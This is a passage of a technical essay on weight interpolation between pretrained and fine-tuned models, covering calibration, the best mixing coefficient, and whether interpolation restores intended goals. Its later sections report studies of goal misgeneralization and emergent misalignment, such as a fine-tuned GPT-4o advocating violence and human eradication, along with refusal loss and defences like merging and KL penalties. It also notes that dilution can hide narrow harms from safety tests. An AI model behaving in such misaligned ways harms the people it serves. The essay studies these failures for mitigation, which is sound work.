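After 60 passes through the data, averaging the weights halved the calibration error. After full training, averaging the weights reduced the error by only about 5%, while averaging probabilities reduced it by more than half. These networks were trained separately, so the results show a possible effect of averaging but don't measure its effect in WiSE-FT.

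Kiss and colleagues also found that, near an endpoint, each of the mixture's scores was close to a constant multiple of that endpoint's score. If the constant is below 1, much of the change in confidence amounts to temperature scaling, but the change in accuracy does not. They confirmed this by replacing the mixture's scores with rescaled endpoint scores plus random noise of matching size. Accuracy did not improve significantly when the amount of noise was the same for every score, and it fell when the noise varied with the size of the score.

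Testing whether mixing improves calibration beyond temperature scaling would require fitting a separate temperature for the zero-shot model, the fine-tuned model and each mixture, then comparing them on shifted data. Tu and colleagues come closest to this comparison, and zero-shot CLIP was the best calibrated of their temperature-scaled models. It is safer to conclude that mixing repairs much of the miscalibration caused by fine-tuning. There is not yet evidence that it improves on the calibration of a well-calibrated starting model.

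### When the wrong model is more confident

A model with larger scores has more influence on an average, so unequal confidence can change a mixture's answers. If fine-tuning multiplies all of a model's scores by 5, averaging them equally with the zero-shot scores gives the same answers as giving the uninflated fine-tuned scores a weight of 5/6. More generally, if fine-tuning inflates the scores by c, an equal mixture gives the same answers as an uninflated one with α = c/(1 + c), where α is the fine-tuned model's weight.

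In score averaging, a uniform difference in confidence changes the best α but not the highest accuracy along the path, because every mixture available without the difference is still on the path. The difference does harm if α is fixed at 0.5, or if the overconfidence varies between images or datasets. The fine-tuned CLIP model is much more overconfident on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, so the α that balances the models on one dataset can leave them unbalanced on the other.

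Lin and colleagues' proposition on unequal scaling covers the fixed equal mixture of the two networks from their counting model, each with two invariant and three spurious features of its own. They multiply both the encoder and head of the second network by λ, which multiplies its scores by λ². They prove that if λ is above √5, the mixture's accuracy falls by more than (34/729)p³, where p is again the chance that a spurious link breaks.

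The threshold follows from the number of features. The first network has five, so its correct answer can lead a given wrong one by at most 5. When the second network is wrong, its wrong answer leads by 1, and scaling raises this lead above 5. The first network can then no longer correct the error and can only break the second network's ties. With q = p/3, the mixture's error becomes 2q³ + 15q⁶. At p = 0.9, its accuracy is 93.5%, compared with 97.3% for a balanced mixture and 86.5% for either network alone. The remaining gain comes entirely from breaking ties, which would be rare in a real network, so such a mixture might gain almost nothing there.

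To prevent the imbalance, Lin and colleagues proposed BANG (balanced averaging), which changes the fine-tuning and then mixes the weights as usual. It uses one or both of two established methods:

- Label smoothing trains the model toward, say, 90% for the correct category instead of 100%, and spreads the rest over the others. Inflating the scores without limit then no longer lowers the loss.
- Mixup blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion.

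The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The number after "label smoothing" is the probability taken from the correct category. The row for colour changes is included for comparison, as a form of data augmentation that did not reduce overconfidence.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet-A, fine-tuned | ImageNet-A, mixture | Shifted average, fine-tuned | Shifted average, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
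| Standard | 36.7 | 52.2 | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| Colour changes | 37.3 | 53.2 | 54.2 | 63.4 |
| Label smoothing, 0.05 | 37.7 | 54.7 | 53.6 | 63.6 |
| Label smoothing, 0.10 | 38.3 | 55.2 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| Label smoothing, 0.20 | 36.9 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 63.4 |
| Mixup | 43.7 | 57.9 | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 43.6 | 58.2 | 56.6 | 64.9 |

With both methods, the mixture's average accuracy on shifted data rises from 63.0 to 64.9, while its ImageNet accuracy stays about the same (81.6 against 81.7). About three-fifths of the gain on shifted data comes from ImageNet-A. However, the fine-tuned model also improves by 2.8 points on shifted data, almost entirely because of Mixup. That improvement could explain the mixture's gain even if confidence has no effect.

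Label smoothing on its own gives a cleaner comparison. At strengths of 0.05 and 0.20, the fine-tuned model is slightly worse than the standard one on shifted data, but the mixture improves by 0.6 and 0.4 points. These differences are small, and colour changes also add 0.4. The pattern is stronger on ImageNet-A, where the standard model is badly overconfident. Label smoothing adds between 0.2 and 1.6 points to the fine-tuned model and between 2.0 and 3.0 to the mixture. Flipping, rotating or recolouring the training images adds at most 1.0 to the mixture. However, label smoothing makes the mixture about half a point worse on ImageNet-R.

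Lin and colleagues also looked at images that the zero-shot model classifies correctly and the fine-tuned model does not. They measured each model's margin, which is its probability for the correct category minus its highest probability for a wrong one. With standard fine-tuning, the two models' average margins on these images sum to a negative number, so the fine-tuned model's mistakes tend to prevail. With BANG, the sum is positive on average, and the share of test data made up of such images that the mixture gets right rose from 10.6% to 13.4%, averaged over the five shifted datasets. The fine-tuned model's better accuracy does not readily explain this increase, because a more accurate model should leave fewer such mistakes to correct.

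Lin and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of confidence from that of a better endpoint by scaling down the standard fine-tuned model's weights during mixing. When they scaled only the head, accuracy under distribution shift stayed at 63.0. Scaling the whole network raised it to 64.1, an increase more than half as large as BANG's. They conclude that the encoder must be rebalanced too, since a temperature changes only the final scores, not the earlier layers.

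As written, the whole-network version is (1−α)θ0 + αθ1, with the best α between 0.2 and 0.5 chosen separately for each shifted dataset. This is ordinary WiSE-FT with α tuned on the test data. Such tuning can raise accuracy even if confidence plays no part. A fairer control would tune α the same way for the standard and BANG models. If the gap between them closed, BANG's benefit would come mainly from making α = 0.5 a better choice.

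## Why the best mixture for shifted data lies nearer the zero-shot model

The best value of α depends on the test data. Wortsman and colleagues published the accuracy of mixtures at values of α in steps of 0.05. The table gives the value with the highest accuracy for each of the two CLIP models whose full networks they fine-tuned on ImageNet, or a range where neighbouring values tie.

| Test set | Best α, ViT-L/14@336px | α within half a point of that peak | Best α, ViT-B/16 |
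|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 0.60–0.70 | 0.45–0.90 | 0.65–0.75 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.50 | 0.40–0.70 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 0.35–0.40 | 0.25–0.55 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.25–0.35 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.25–0.30 |
| ObjectNet | 0.25–0.30 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.20–0.30 | 0.10–0.40 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 0.35 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.40 |

The curves are flat near the top. With the larger model, an equal mixture is 0.3 points below the peak on ImageNet and at most 1.1 points below it on any shifted set. With the smaller model, the gap on ImageNet-A is larger, at 2.4 points. Small differences in where the curves peak therefore mean little, but the difference between ImageNet and the shifted average is too large to dismiss. At α = 0.35, the larger model scores 85.7% on ImageNet, below the fine-tuned model's 86.2%. At α = 0.65, its shifted average is 75.5%,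 1.9 points below the peak.

The peaks also occur at different values of α when fine-tuning changes only the head, in which case averaging weights is exactly the same as averaging predictions. For the larger model, ImageNet accuracy then peaks at α = 0.80 to 0.95, while average accuracy on the shifted datasets peaks at 0.50. Zhu and colleagues also found that averages of zero-shot and fine-tuned models are most accurate on reference and shifted data at different values of α. An explanation therefore shouldn't depend on anything specific to averaging weights.

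### A model with one direction

The simplest explanation is that shifted data call for only part of the change that fine-tuning makes. We can illustrate this by extending the one-weight shrinkage example to a second dataset. There, fine-tuning moved the weight by d, the best distance for the reference data, plus a random error with variance v, and the best α was d²/(d² + v). Suppose that the best distance for the shifted data is dₛ. A mixture moves the weight by α times as much as fine-tuning did, so its expected squared error on shifted data is

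(αd − dₛ)² + α²v,

which is smallest at

α = d·dₛ/(d² + v).

With d = 1, v = 0.25 and dₛ = 0.5, the best values are 0.8 on reference data and 0.4 on shifted data.

| α | Reference error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Fine-tuning cuts error on the reference data to a quarter of the zero-shot model's and doubles error on the shifted data, but on each dataset some mixtures have lower error than either model. The mixture that is best for the reference data does no better on the shifted data than the zero-shot model. An equal mixture comes close to the lowest error any mixture reaches on the shifted data, because error rises only with the square of the distance from the best α.

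The ratio of the two optima is dₛ/d, because the noise cancels. Noise therefore moves both peaks toward the zero-shot model in the same proportion. Without noise (v = 0), the peaks would still be apart, at 1 and 0.5.

A real network has many directions, and each affects the error on a given dataset by a different amount. If h is the importance of a direction for the dataset in question, the best α for that dataset becomes

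Σ h·d·dₛ / Σ h(d² + v),

where the sums run over all directions, and dₛ equals d when the dataset is the reference data. This allows a second reason for the peaks to separate. Fine-tuning is noisiest in directions about which its examples contain little information, and those directions may matter more on unfamiliar images.

Suppose there are two directions, with d = dₛ = 1 in both, and noise of 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second. If the second direction is a hundredth as important as the first on reference data, the best α for that data is 0.90. If the two directions are equally important on shifted data, the best α for that data falls to 0.65, even though the change needed is the same for both datasets.

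These examples, which use arbitrary numbers, show that a single mixing coefficient cannot be best for two datasets if they benefit from different amounts of the weight change from fine-tuning, or if noise in that change harms performance on one more than on the other. They don't show which of these reasons applies to CLIP.

### The gap between the endpoints

The two-model error formula leads to the same result and is easier to compare with experiments. We can rewrite its best mixture as

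best α = ½ + (A − B)/(2D),

where A and B are the errors of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and D is the mean squared difference between their predictions. If the fine-tuned model is better, the peak lies above one half. If the zero-shot model is better, it lies below. In the one-direction example, D is 1.25 on both datasets, while A − B changes from 0.75 on reference data to −0.25 on shifted data. The peak therefore moves from 0.8 to 0.4.

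Wortsman and colleagues published curves for six fully fine-tuned models, which allow a rough test. The table orders the models by how much worse or better fine-tuning made them on shifted data. BASIC-M is a smaller version of BASIC-L.

| Model | Fine-tuned minus zero-shot, shifted average | Best α, shifted average | Best α, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L | −7.8 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.50–0.80 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | −4.7 | 0.35 | 0.60–0.70 |
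| CLIP ViT-B/16 | −4.3 | 0.40 | 0.65–0.75 |
| BASIC-M | −1.3 | 0.45 | 0.75–1.00 |
| ALIGN | +0.4 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Vision transformer, JFT-300M | +4.5 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.90–1.00 |

The peak on shifted data moves steadily toward the fine-tuned model as the gap changes from negative to positive. ALIGN's endpoints are almost equally accurate, and its peak is almost exactly in the middle. The JFT model is better after fine-tuning even on shifted data, and its peak is past the middle, toward the fine-tuned model. So the best mixture for shifted data is not always closer to the zero-shot weights than to the fine-tuned ones, but in all six models it is closer to the zero-shot weights than the best mixture for ImageNet is.

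The gap explains the ImageNet column less well. Fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by 13.0 points for the smaller CLIP model, 11.8 for ALIGN and 12.5 for the JFT model, but CLIP's peak is at about 0.7 and the other two are at 0.9 or above. One possible reason is that CLIP's learning rate was six times as high (3 × 10⁻⁵ against 5 × 10⁻⁶). If a higher learning rate adds more noise, CLIP's peak would be lower under the one-direction model. The models also differ in their pretraining data and in other details of fine-tuning, so the learning rate may not be the cause.

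### Overconfidence

The formulas apply to squared error, and accuracy can peak at a different mixture. On ImageNet-V2, the larger CLIP model gains 6.3 points from fine-tuning, so the two-model formula suggests a peak above 0.50. Accuracy peaks at 0.50, although it is only 0.2 points lower at 0.65.

Overconfidence could move the peak toward the zero-shot model in this way, because inflated scores give the fine-tuned model more influence than its nominal share. If fine-tuning doubled the scores, the best nominal shares in the one-direction example would fall from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.67 and 0.25.

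If fine-tuning inflates scores equally on reference and shifted data, both accuracy peaks move toward the zero-shot model, but this does not separate peaks that would otherwise coincide. Such peaks separate only if the fine-tuned model is more overconfident on shifted data than on reference data, as fine-tuned CLIP is on ImageNet-A.

With ALIGN, Wortsman and colleagues rescaled the zero-shot model's scores to match its accuracy on ImageNet before mixing, but the peaks for reference and shifted data were still far apart. They adjusted only one endpoint, and only on reference data, so the result doesn't rule out a contribution from overconfidence on shifted data. A more direct test would be whether label smoothing or Mixup moves the shifted peak toward the fine-tuned model.

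### When the peak should move toward the fine-tuned model

In the one-direction model, the shifted peak lies between the endpoints only if dₛ is above zero and below d + v/d. If dₛ is zero or negative, fine-tuning does not help on the shifted data, and the zero-shot model is best. If dₛ equals d, the two peaks coincide. As dₛ rises above d, the best mixture moves toward the fine-tuned model, reaches it at d + v/d, and would then lie beyond it. In the two-model formula, a poor zero-shot model, with a large A, should also push the peak toward α = 1.

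ImageNet-V2 is a good test of the case in which dₛ is close to d, because its makers tried to reproduce ImageNet's test set. Its peak should be close to ImageNet's and above those of the other shifted sets. The peak is at 0.70 for the smaller CLIP model, the same as on ImageNet, at about 0.75 to 0.90 for ALIGN, and at 0.85 to 0.95 for the JFT model. In five of the six models, ImageNet-V2 has the highest peak of the five shifted sets. The exception is BASIC-L, with a peak at 0.20 to 0.30. Fine-tuning lowers its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 0.7 points, so the two-model formula also predicts a peak below one half.

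*Regularized Training with Generated Datasets for Name-Only Transfer of Vision-Language Models* (2024) trains CLIP on computer-generated images of each category and tests it on real ones, so the generated images are the reference data and the real ones are the shifted data. A fixed α of 0.2 gave consistently large gains across 11 datasets. But the best value for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, was 1.0, which the paper attributes to the unusual realism of the generated satellite images. Mixing did not beat the zero-shot model on aircraft models and dishes, where the generator handled fine distinctions badly. These results are consistent with the best α depending on how much of the training remains useful on the shifted data. EuroSAT's best α might also be high because zero-shot CLIP is weak on satellite images. In the WiSE-FT experiments, it scored only 28.0% on the reference data of a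 different satellite task.

The pattern is less clear when the zero-shot model is weak. The WiSE-FT experiments include two tasks on which the zero-shot model did far worse than the fine-tuned one, even on shifted data. On the wildlife task, the best mixture scored only 0.3 points more than an equal mixture. On satellite images from the worst-performing region, accuracy was 23.8% for the zero-shot model, 46.0% for the fine-tuned model, 49.5% for the equal mixture and 49.7% for the best mixture. Wortsman and colleagues do not give the best α for either task, but the equal mixture scored close to the best on both. Given the gap of over 20 points between the endpoints, one might have expected a peak much nearer the fine-tuned model.

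The results on Camelyon are quite different. This dataset contains small tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to decide whether each contains a tumour. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on images from some hospitals and tested it on images from another. The "few examples" rows average results from three training sets of 3,000 to 30,000 images, while the full set has about 300,000.

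| Training data | Test data | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | reference | 50.5 | 75.7 | 99.5 |
| Full | shifted | 51.6 | 70.6 | 94.3 |
| Few examples | reference | 50.5 | 61.3 | 91.2 |
| Few examples | shifted | 51.6 | 60.0 | 87.7 |

The fine-tuned model is much better than the equal mixture in every row. A peak could still lie between 0.5 and 1, because Singh and colleagues tried only three values of α. The equal mixture's performance gets no closer to the fine-tuned model's when there are fewer examples, although the added noise should favour a smaller α. The one-direction model gives this result if d is so large that d²/(d² + v) stays close to 1 even when v grows.

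The zero-shot model does much better than guessing on the wildlife task, but barely better on the tumour task. In Singh and colleagues' version of the wildlife task, zero-shot CLIP had an average accuracy of 16.8% across 182 species, where guessing would give about 0.5%. On Camelyon, the tumour task, it scored 51.6%, where guessing would give 50%. A weak model can still correct some of a better model's mistakes, but one at chance can add almost nothing. This may also explain why accuracy rose steadily with α for CLIP models with weaker pretraining.

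On Camelyon's shifted data, the equal mixtures are also less accurate than the average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' accuracies. With the full training set, that average is 72.9%, while the mixture reaches 70.6%. With few examples, the average is 69.6% and the mixture reaches 60.0%. Averaging two models' predictions never raises squared error above the average of their squared errors, so something else must be involved. Fine-tuning may have moved the weights too far for averaging them to work well. Or the zero-shot model may favour one of the two answers regardless of the image, in which case averaging would add a constant bias to the fine-tuned model's scores and turn correct answers into wrong ones.

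### Objects that a detector can no longer find

Object detection shows the same trade-off. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned broadly pretrained detectors on narrow domains, such as one with 247 labelled images and 22 categories. They then measured coverage, the share of objects outside the new domain's categories that at least one of a detector's 300 top-ranked boxes still encloses closely enough. Coverage fell on all four kinds of detector they tested, while accuracy on the new domain rose.

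They mixed the pretrained weights back into three of the detectors on two domains, which gave six combinations. For each combination, they chose the mixture that maximised the average gain in coverage on the other five, while allowing an average loss of one point in accuracy on the new domain. All six choices fell between α = 0.73 and α = 0.75 (the paper states the pretrained share, about 0.25). Coverage rose in every held-out combination, and accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points.

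This α is much closer to the fine-tuned model than CLIP's best mixtures for shifted data are, but it is a compromise, not the peak of either curve. When Bui and colleagues allowed an average accuracy loss of only a quarter of a point, the chosen α rose to about 0.85, and when they allowed five points, it fell to about 0.64. Each looser limit led to a larger pretrained share, which implies that coverage was still rising as α fell past 0.75 and peaked somewhere nearer the pretrained model.

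Accuracy on the new domain falls steeply as the mixture moves toward the pretrained model. For one detector, it was 80.0 at α = 0.75, 66.6 at 0.5 and 24.2 at 0.25. The pretrained models knew little about the new categories, so the reference peak should lie near the fine-tuned end. The classification layers also had to change shape, so they kept their fine-tuned values at every α and fitted the rest of the network less well as α fell. Unlike WiSE-FT's image classifiers, these detectors have no working model for the new task at α = 0.

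### Supervised and reinforcement learning

The peak's location also depends on the kind of training. *OPDArena* compares two ways of teaching mathematics to five Qwen base models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce fixed solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions that the model writes itself. The study varies α from 0 to 2, where values above 1 continue past the trained weights in the same direction. It measures accuracy on five mathematics tests and seven tests of other abilities, such as general knowledge and following instructions.

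With Qwen3-8B, supervised training raised mathematics accuracy by 16.0 points and lowered accuracy on the other tests by 2.8 points. Reinforcement learning raised mathematics accuracy by 14.1 points and accuracy on the other tests by 0.8 points. Along the path, the models trained with reinforcement learning stayed near the base model's accuracy on the other tests, even when α was above 1. The supervised models lost accuracy faster as α increased.

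*OPDArena* also looks for "sweet spots", values of α at which a model beats its trained version on both groups of tests. Where sweet spots occur, those for supervised training lie below 1, part of the way back toward the base model, while those for reinforcement learning lie above 1, further from the base model than the trained version is.

The one-direction model can reproduce both results with a small change. The best α on the task itself can exceed 1 if training stops short of the best displacement. For example, if training covers only 70% of the distance, with d = 1 and a noise variance of 0.05, the best α is 0.7/(0.49 + 0.05) = 1.3. If the movement also has little effect on other tasks, accuracy on them stays nearly flat along the path, so returning toward the base model recovers almost no accuracy.

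Measurements of the models' predictions support the second condition. *OPDArena* uses a standard measure of the difference between distributions to compare the probabilities each model assigns to the next word or word fragment before and after training. Supervised training changed Qwen3-8B's predictions twice as much as reinforcement learning did on mathematics, but about 13 times as much on the other tests. The difference in accuracy along the path therefore seems to come largely from how much the training affects predictions outside its own task.

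Those tests are a harder case than shifted versions of the training task. Recognizing a sketch of a lemon takes much of the same knowledge as recognizing a photograph of one, so some of the fine-tuning should help. Training on mathematics may not help a model recall facts at all, and then dₛ is close to zero and the base model is already near the best point on the path. *OPDArena* notes that the learning rate and the length of training can also move the sweet spots. Their positions therefore don't establish a fixed difference between the two kinds of training.

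## Whether the theories predict that a narrowly fine-tuned model keeps its intended goals

Fine-tuning can change a model's goals as well as its accuracy. If mixing in the original weights restores accuracy on shifted data, it might also restore the original goals, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes goal misgeneralization, a failure in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies to a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, agents often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

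Emergent misalignment occurs when training a language model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave broadly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found harmful behaviour unrelated to coding. The model suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated human eradication, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

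The language model's old weights are worth interpolating back toward because the model behaved well before the narrow training. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal in its only training, and its starting weights did not encode a better one.

### What each account implies

The theories concern prediction error, so their implications for goals are inferences.

If narrow training shifts behaviour the same way in every run, the shift is bias in bias-variance terms, and averaging several runs does not remove it. CoinRun seems to be an example. Because the coin is always at the end of the level in training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward. Every run may learn to reach the end, much as every ColoredMNIST network relied on colour.

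**Feature diversity.** This account applies to a fine-tuned model and its original only if the two err on different inputs. If the original model always behaves as intended, its error A and the error product C in the two-model formula are both zero. The mixture's error is then α²B, where B is the fine-tuned model's error, and it is lowest at α = 0, which is the original model.

If the original model has a small error, say A = 0.01 against B = 0.25 for the fine-tuned model, a mixture beats the original only when the correlation between their errors is below 0.2. Even with no correlation, the best mixture (α = 0.04) lowers the error only from 0.0100 to 0.0096.

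**Shrinkage** predicts that moving back toward θ0 will undo part of the unwanted change but also lose some of the new skill. Suppose we measure both by squared distance, and the skill needs the full change while good behaviour needs none of it. At α = 0.8, the skill's error is then only 4% of what it was before fine-tuning, and the unwanted change has fallen to 64% of its full size. The skill loses little because it is near its optimum, where its error barely responds to α, while the unwanted change responds steeply. But if both scores change linearly with α, the same step loses a fifth of the skill to remove a fifth of the harm, and choosing at random between the two models for each request would do as well.

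These theories don't predict that a mixture will be better aligned than the original model. Their formulas allow it if the narrow training happens to correct faults in the original, but they give no reason to expect that it will.

### When alignment is the fine-tuning task

The best-known study of averaging and alignment examines the opposite case, where alignment is itself the fine-tuning step. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward answers that score well on a learned measure of human preference, and some of the model's earlier abilities decline, a loss called the alignment tax. Here θ0 is the model before RLHF and θ1 is the aligned model.

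In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation to measure the abilities a 3-billion-parameter model lost during RLHF. They compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on distance from θ0, LoRA and distillation. Averaging gave a better trade-off between abilities and preference score than nearly all of them, but recovering abilities still lowered the preference score.

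Their explanation extends the counting model of spurious features to two different tasks. Each model uses n features, the two models share n_o of them, and each feature fails with probability p. The gain from averaging when the tasks have the same set of possible answers, minus the gain when they have no answers in common, is

F(√2(1−p)n/√(n + n_o)) − F((1−p)√n),

where F is an increasing function. With no shared features, the first argument is √2 times the second. With all features shared, the arguments are equal and the difference vanishes. So averaging should help when the tasks are similar and the models use different cues for them.

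Lin and colleagues reasoned that tasks are most alike in a network's early layers, where better word representations would help with any of them. They averaged one third of the layers at a time and left the rest at their RLHF values. As they expected, averaging the first third improved both the preference score and the other abilities.

This led them to give each third its own α. With a mean α of 0.2, the method raised one 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32% and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. A second model's win rate rose from 11.3% to 11.5%, which could easily be noise. In the paper's formula, α = 0.2 gives the RLHF weights only a one-fifth share, which is surprisingly small for a mixture that keeps its preference score.

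A mixture can therefore score higher on preference than the aligned model it came from. But the training targeted preference, so this resembles WiSE-FT's gain on ImageNet more than the recovery of a lost goal. The same caution applies to the claim in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, that Hu and colleagues' interpolation improves alignment and calibration together. The gains on exams such as MMLU-Pro were in accuracy.

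The feature argument gives little reason to expect averaging to help with emergent misalignment. If the cues for writing code are irrelevant to answering someone who is bored, the tasks are dissimilar and averaging has no shared useful cues to combine.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

A more direct test starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three such models on harmless data for four tasks, then interpolated back toward the original. They chose α based on task performance, not safety. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. "Harmful answers" is the percentage of 330 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, according to an automatic classifier. The original model answered 1.2% of them harmfully.

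| Task | Task score, original | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, mixture | Harmful answers, fine-tuned | Harmful answers, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Medical advice | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Writing code | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Using tools | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The mixture scores higher than both the original and fine-tuned models on every task, but its rate of harmful answers always lies between theirs. The two-model formula gives this pattern when the original model has a lot to learn about the task and almost nothing to learn about refusing. Across all three models, the mixture had the best task score in nine of 12 cases.

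Mixing the weights removed over 90% of the increase in harmful answers after medical fine-tuning, but only about half of the increase after fine-tuning on reasoning. The task score rose slightly in both cases, so the unwanted change and the skill responded differently to α.

On a second set of 520 harmful requests, the mixture gave fewer harmful answers than both endpoints in three of the 12 cases. The largest drop from the original model in those three cases was from 0.58% to 0.06%, or from three harmful answers to fewer than one on average. That difference is too small to count the mixture as safer than the original.

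Farn and colleagues used only harmless training data and plain requests, with no attempts to trick the model. Refusal is also a narrow test. Later methods restore it more selectively. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges a fine-tuned model's layers with those of a safety-trained model only where their safety has degraded. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) writes the original model's "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals, back into the fine-tuned weights. Such repairs depend on knowing which behaviour to restore, and a changed goal might not show up as fewer refusals.

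### Diluting a misaligned model

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, come closest to testing the accounts on emergent misalignment. They took LoRA adapters (small added matrices) from models trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and merged each with either a misaligned adapter from the other domain or a harmless one. In the table, α is the first adapter's share, and each figure is the percentage of broad misalignment that the merged model kept. For two misaligned adapters, 100% means the merged model falls on the straight line between them.

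| Model | Merged with | α = 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | another misaligned adapter | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | a harmless adapter | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | another misaligned adapter | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 92 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | a harmless adapter | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging two misaligned models leaves most of the misalignment in place, even though the models were trained on different subjects. We would expect this if the misalignment comes from bias.

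Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found a possible reason. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked each model's attention heads (components that move information between words) by their contribution to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. When they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model, each model's rate of misaligned answers fell, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial model and from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical one. The test used only nine prompts.

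Some of the misalignment may still be variance between training runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two random seeds each. Only two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds than a version trained on secure code. Three more did so with one seed, but in all three the other seed's estimate was in the same direction, so averaging the two runs would probably reduce the shift without removing it.

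Merging with a harmless adapter has a very different effect from merging with a misaligned one. By α = 0.5 the broad misalignment is almost gone, whereas the formula α²B would leave a quarter of it. The two measures differ because a judge model counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100, so modest improvements in many answers can bring the count down to almost zero.

This path also differs from WiSE-FT's because it leads to the model with the harmless adapter rather than to the original model. Zhou and Rodolà ran a control closer to WiSE-FT, in which they scaled down the misaligned adapter Δ without mixing in another adapter. This interpolates toward the original model, since θ0 + αΔ = (1−α)θ0 + α(θ0 + Δ). They report a result in the same direction.

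Broad misalignment also faded before the narrow harm that the adapter had learned. With the medical adapter on Qwen at α = 0.6, 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the bad medical advice remained. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of 28 comparisons and never significantly reversed, and no comparison reversed when the judge's cutoffs changed. The two behaviours therefore respond differently to α, as a good compromise requires. But this also makes safety testing harder, because someone who dilutes a suspect model and tests it with general questions may find nothing wrong while the narrow harm persists.

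### Penalties, early stopping and better data

Interpolation is applied after training, whereas *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to keep a model close to its original behaviour during training. One method penalised changes in the model's predictions on the training examples (a KL penalty), and another penalised changes in its internal features. Another mixed in 5% extra data, made up of ordinary questions with good answers. One version of this method selected examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did.

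They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table averages their percentages over these four datasets. Each result comes from a single run.

| Training | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Harmful data only | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| With KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
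| With feature penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| With random extra data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| With selected extra data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

Narrow misalignment here measures whether the model can still learn the behaviour in its training data. The KL penalty removed over 90% of the broad misalignment but also almost half of the narrow behaviour. The selected data removed slightly more of the broad misalignment and left the narrow behaviour intact. The feature penalty did almost nothing at the strength used.

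In linear regression, penalizing changes to the model's predictions on the training inputs is equivalent to interpolating the weights, so the KL result is the closest of these to a WiSE-FT mixture. Broad misalignment falls first, as it does in Zhou and Rodolà's dilutions.

Such a penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues taught the model arithmetic with the meanings of the operation symbols swapped. On three versions of this task, the model scored 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning and 33% to 38% when selected extra data was added, but only 0% or 1% with the KL penalty. On questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew, the penalty did no harm (44.6% with it, 41.6% without).

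Early stopping is another way to return partway to the original model, and how well it worked depended on the subject of the fine-tuning data. With insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the task, on average, at the last checkpoint before broad misalignment appeared. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 39% of training progress, and no model could avoid it while keeping 90% of the task. They suggest that medical advice is closer than insecure code to the questions about harm that they used to measure misalignment.

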